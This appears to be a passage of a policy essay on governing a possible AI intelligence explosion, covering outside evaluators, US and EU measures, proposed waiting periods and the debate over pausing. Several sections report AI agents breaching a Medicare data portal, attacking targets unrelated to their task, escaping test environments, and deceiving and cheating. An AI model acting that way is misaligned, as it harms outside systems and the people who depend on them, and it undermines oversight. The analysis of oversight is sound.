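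Some opportunities also expire. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and the people in charge during an explosion will mostly be those who were in charge when it began, because politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years. And some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources of a world with superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it has no reason to share. This is a good argument for negotiating early, but the winner would have to keep its promise when nobody could force it to, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such a promise credible would be very hard.

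"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the effect of speed by imagining the century after 1925 happening in ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. People wouldn't think any faster, so it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

They expect AI to cause a tenfold acceleration of this kind across technology as a whole. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about twofold and covered only AI. But the argument about delays also applies at lower speeds. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate and AI improves at twice its earlier rate, AI will have made what used to be ten years of progress by the time the negotiations end.

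### What outsiders can see

In autumn 2026 the leading AI companies began letting a few outsiders work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower publication rights. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

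This is much better than having no outsiders, but the public may get a conclusion without the evidence for it, as happened when Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Delays also matter more as progress speeds up. A report that comes out two months late leaves readers four months of ordinary progress behind if the pace has doubled, and 20 months behind if it has increased tenfold.

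News of accidents has been slow to reach the people affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

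The delay is more worrying than the damage, because a government that learns of an incident three months late could miss the whole final climb in Bostrom's example of runaway growth. This is true whether the company was slow to notice the problem or slow to report it.

The Medicare breach was one of many incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 published cases of OpenAI's agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In the best-known incident, involving the AI platform Hugging Face, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most are not known to have caused harm. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating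 ambition* (2026) reports that the New York Times found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

These incidents mainly show problems with oversight. Developers can lose track of what their systems are doing, and warnings inside a company may not reach anyone outside it. None of the incidents was an intelligence explosion, even a small one, because the agents weren't improving themselves.

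Outsiders also need to know what to look for. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that most existing data are benchmark scores, which may not reflect how much real research AI does or whether human oversight is keeping up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if every advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious has begun. They suggest choosing a trigger point in advance, such as when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Anthropic's 26% counts work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which may not be the same thing, so it may not be about halfway to that trigger. A trigger is useful only if the companies measure it the same way and have to publish the result.

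### What is in force

| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union powers to evaluate and restrict general-purpose AI models | August 2026 | In force and binding |
| US executive order on government access to models before release | June 2026 | In force, but officially voluntary |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Signed by six companies; voluntary |
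| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | A bill in Congress |
| US ban on recursive self-improvement | November 2026 | A stated priority for the next Congress |
| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before new models work on AI research | November 2026 | Proposed by Anthropic's chief executive |
| The same, but for 14 days | November 2026 | Anthropic's own commitment, as an experiment |
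| Shared limits on how far AI may exceed people | November 2026 | Proposed by OpenAI's leaders |

The American order has had more effect than one would expect of a voluntary measure. It calls for a framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

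These events are evidence against the simplest claim that society is unprepared, because a government that wanted to stop a model did so. But the framework applies before a release, and an intelligence explosion could happen entirely inside a company. If a developer uses its best system only for its own research, the 30 days may never begin.

European law may have a similar gap. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, after their agents had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and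 Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the law doesn't apply at the stage when a self-improving system would be most dangerous.

The White House accord does cover that stage, at least on paper. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

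1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor also checks it.
4. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". If the new usage catches on, warnings about superintelligence will be harder to understand, because people will also use the word for ordinary chatbots.

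The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that it would cover systems people already use. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That ban has a definition problem too, because every leading company is already engaged in recursive self-improvement by Ord's broad definition.

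### Waiting periods and ceilings

Amodei tried to draw a more precise line in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that, although the Hugging Face incident had done little damage, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth.

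Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive people and cheat, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

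Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asked why the AI industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. This is a fair objection to a voluntary plan, but it has less force against Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes legislation. The November essay calls for risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and slower development generally.

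Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. This would lengthen what Ord calls the generation time. Ten full rounds of self-improvement would take at least 20 to 30 months, and an explosion lasting days or weeks would be impossible if every developer obeyed the rule.

The effect on AI progress as a whole would be much smaller, because a company could keep working with its older model while it waited. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the proposed law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The delay to the later milestone is longer because using an old model is a bigger handicap when progress is fast. After a 75-day wait, a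 company's model would be two and a half months out of date at the ordinary pace of progress, but two and a half years out of date if AI made a year's progress every month.

These estimates are medians from a very uncertain model, and Lifland generously assumed that the rule would apply to every small improvement. A company might avoid a rule about "significantly greater" capabilities by improving its systems in many small steps.

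Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day version. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout takeoff. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues.

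In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead argued for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

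Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its text prediction. That is a serious flaw in a safety limit, because a system could become much better at AI research while its score hardly changed.

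All these plans depend on knowing which companies to watch, so they would do little about the small, cheaply equipped group that Byrnes has in mind.

### Resilience or a pause

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) think that this debate focuses too much on what AI can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly it affects the world, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They therefore want to reform institutions, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

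Resilience has a practical advantage over a speed limit because nobody has to predict an explosion to justify it. A government that secures its health records protects them from human criminals as well as AI agents, even if AI progress stalls next year. Resilience also protects against developers who ignore the rules.

The argument about institutions is strongest for the benefits of AI. A hospital has to buy a system, train its staff and change its procedures before patients gain anything. AI can sometimes cause harm without any of these steps. Australia's health service did not have to adopt OpenAI's agent for the agent to breach the Medicare portal. If Patel is right that AI research is easy to check, an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory would not require such steps either.

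People who want a pause think defences could not keep up with superintelligence. Lifland makes this case in reply to Amodei, who had written that the right choices could make the risks "very small" and that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland expects making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, and the American lead over China is much shorter. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

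Much of the disagreement is about how long it would take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks it would take many years. There is no good way to measure this yet, so both views are judgements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

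A temporary pause could also make the later explosion faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested in 2025 that *accelerating* work on algorithms might make an explosion more gradual, because it would leave fewer improvements for AI to find once it took over the research. If companies stopped improving their algorithms but kept buying chips, they would restart with far more computing power and all the easy improvements still available. A pause would be safer if it also limited the supply of chips, or lasted until researchers knew how to control the AI systems that came next.

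Governments would also need years to build resilience by securing old computer systems, training officials and agreeing on emergency plans. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants who did sensitive work could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. Governments may have time to fix such problems if progress stays near its current pace, but if it accelerates sharply, they will need either a head start or a slower intelligence explosion.
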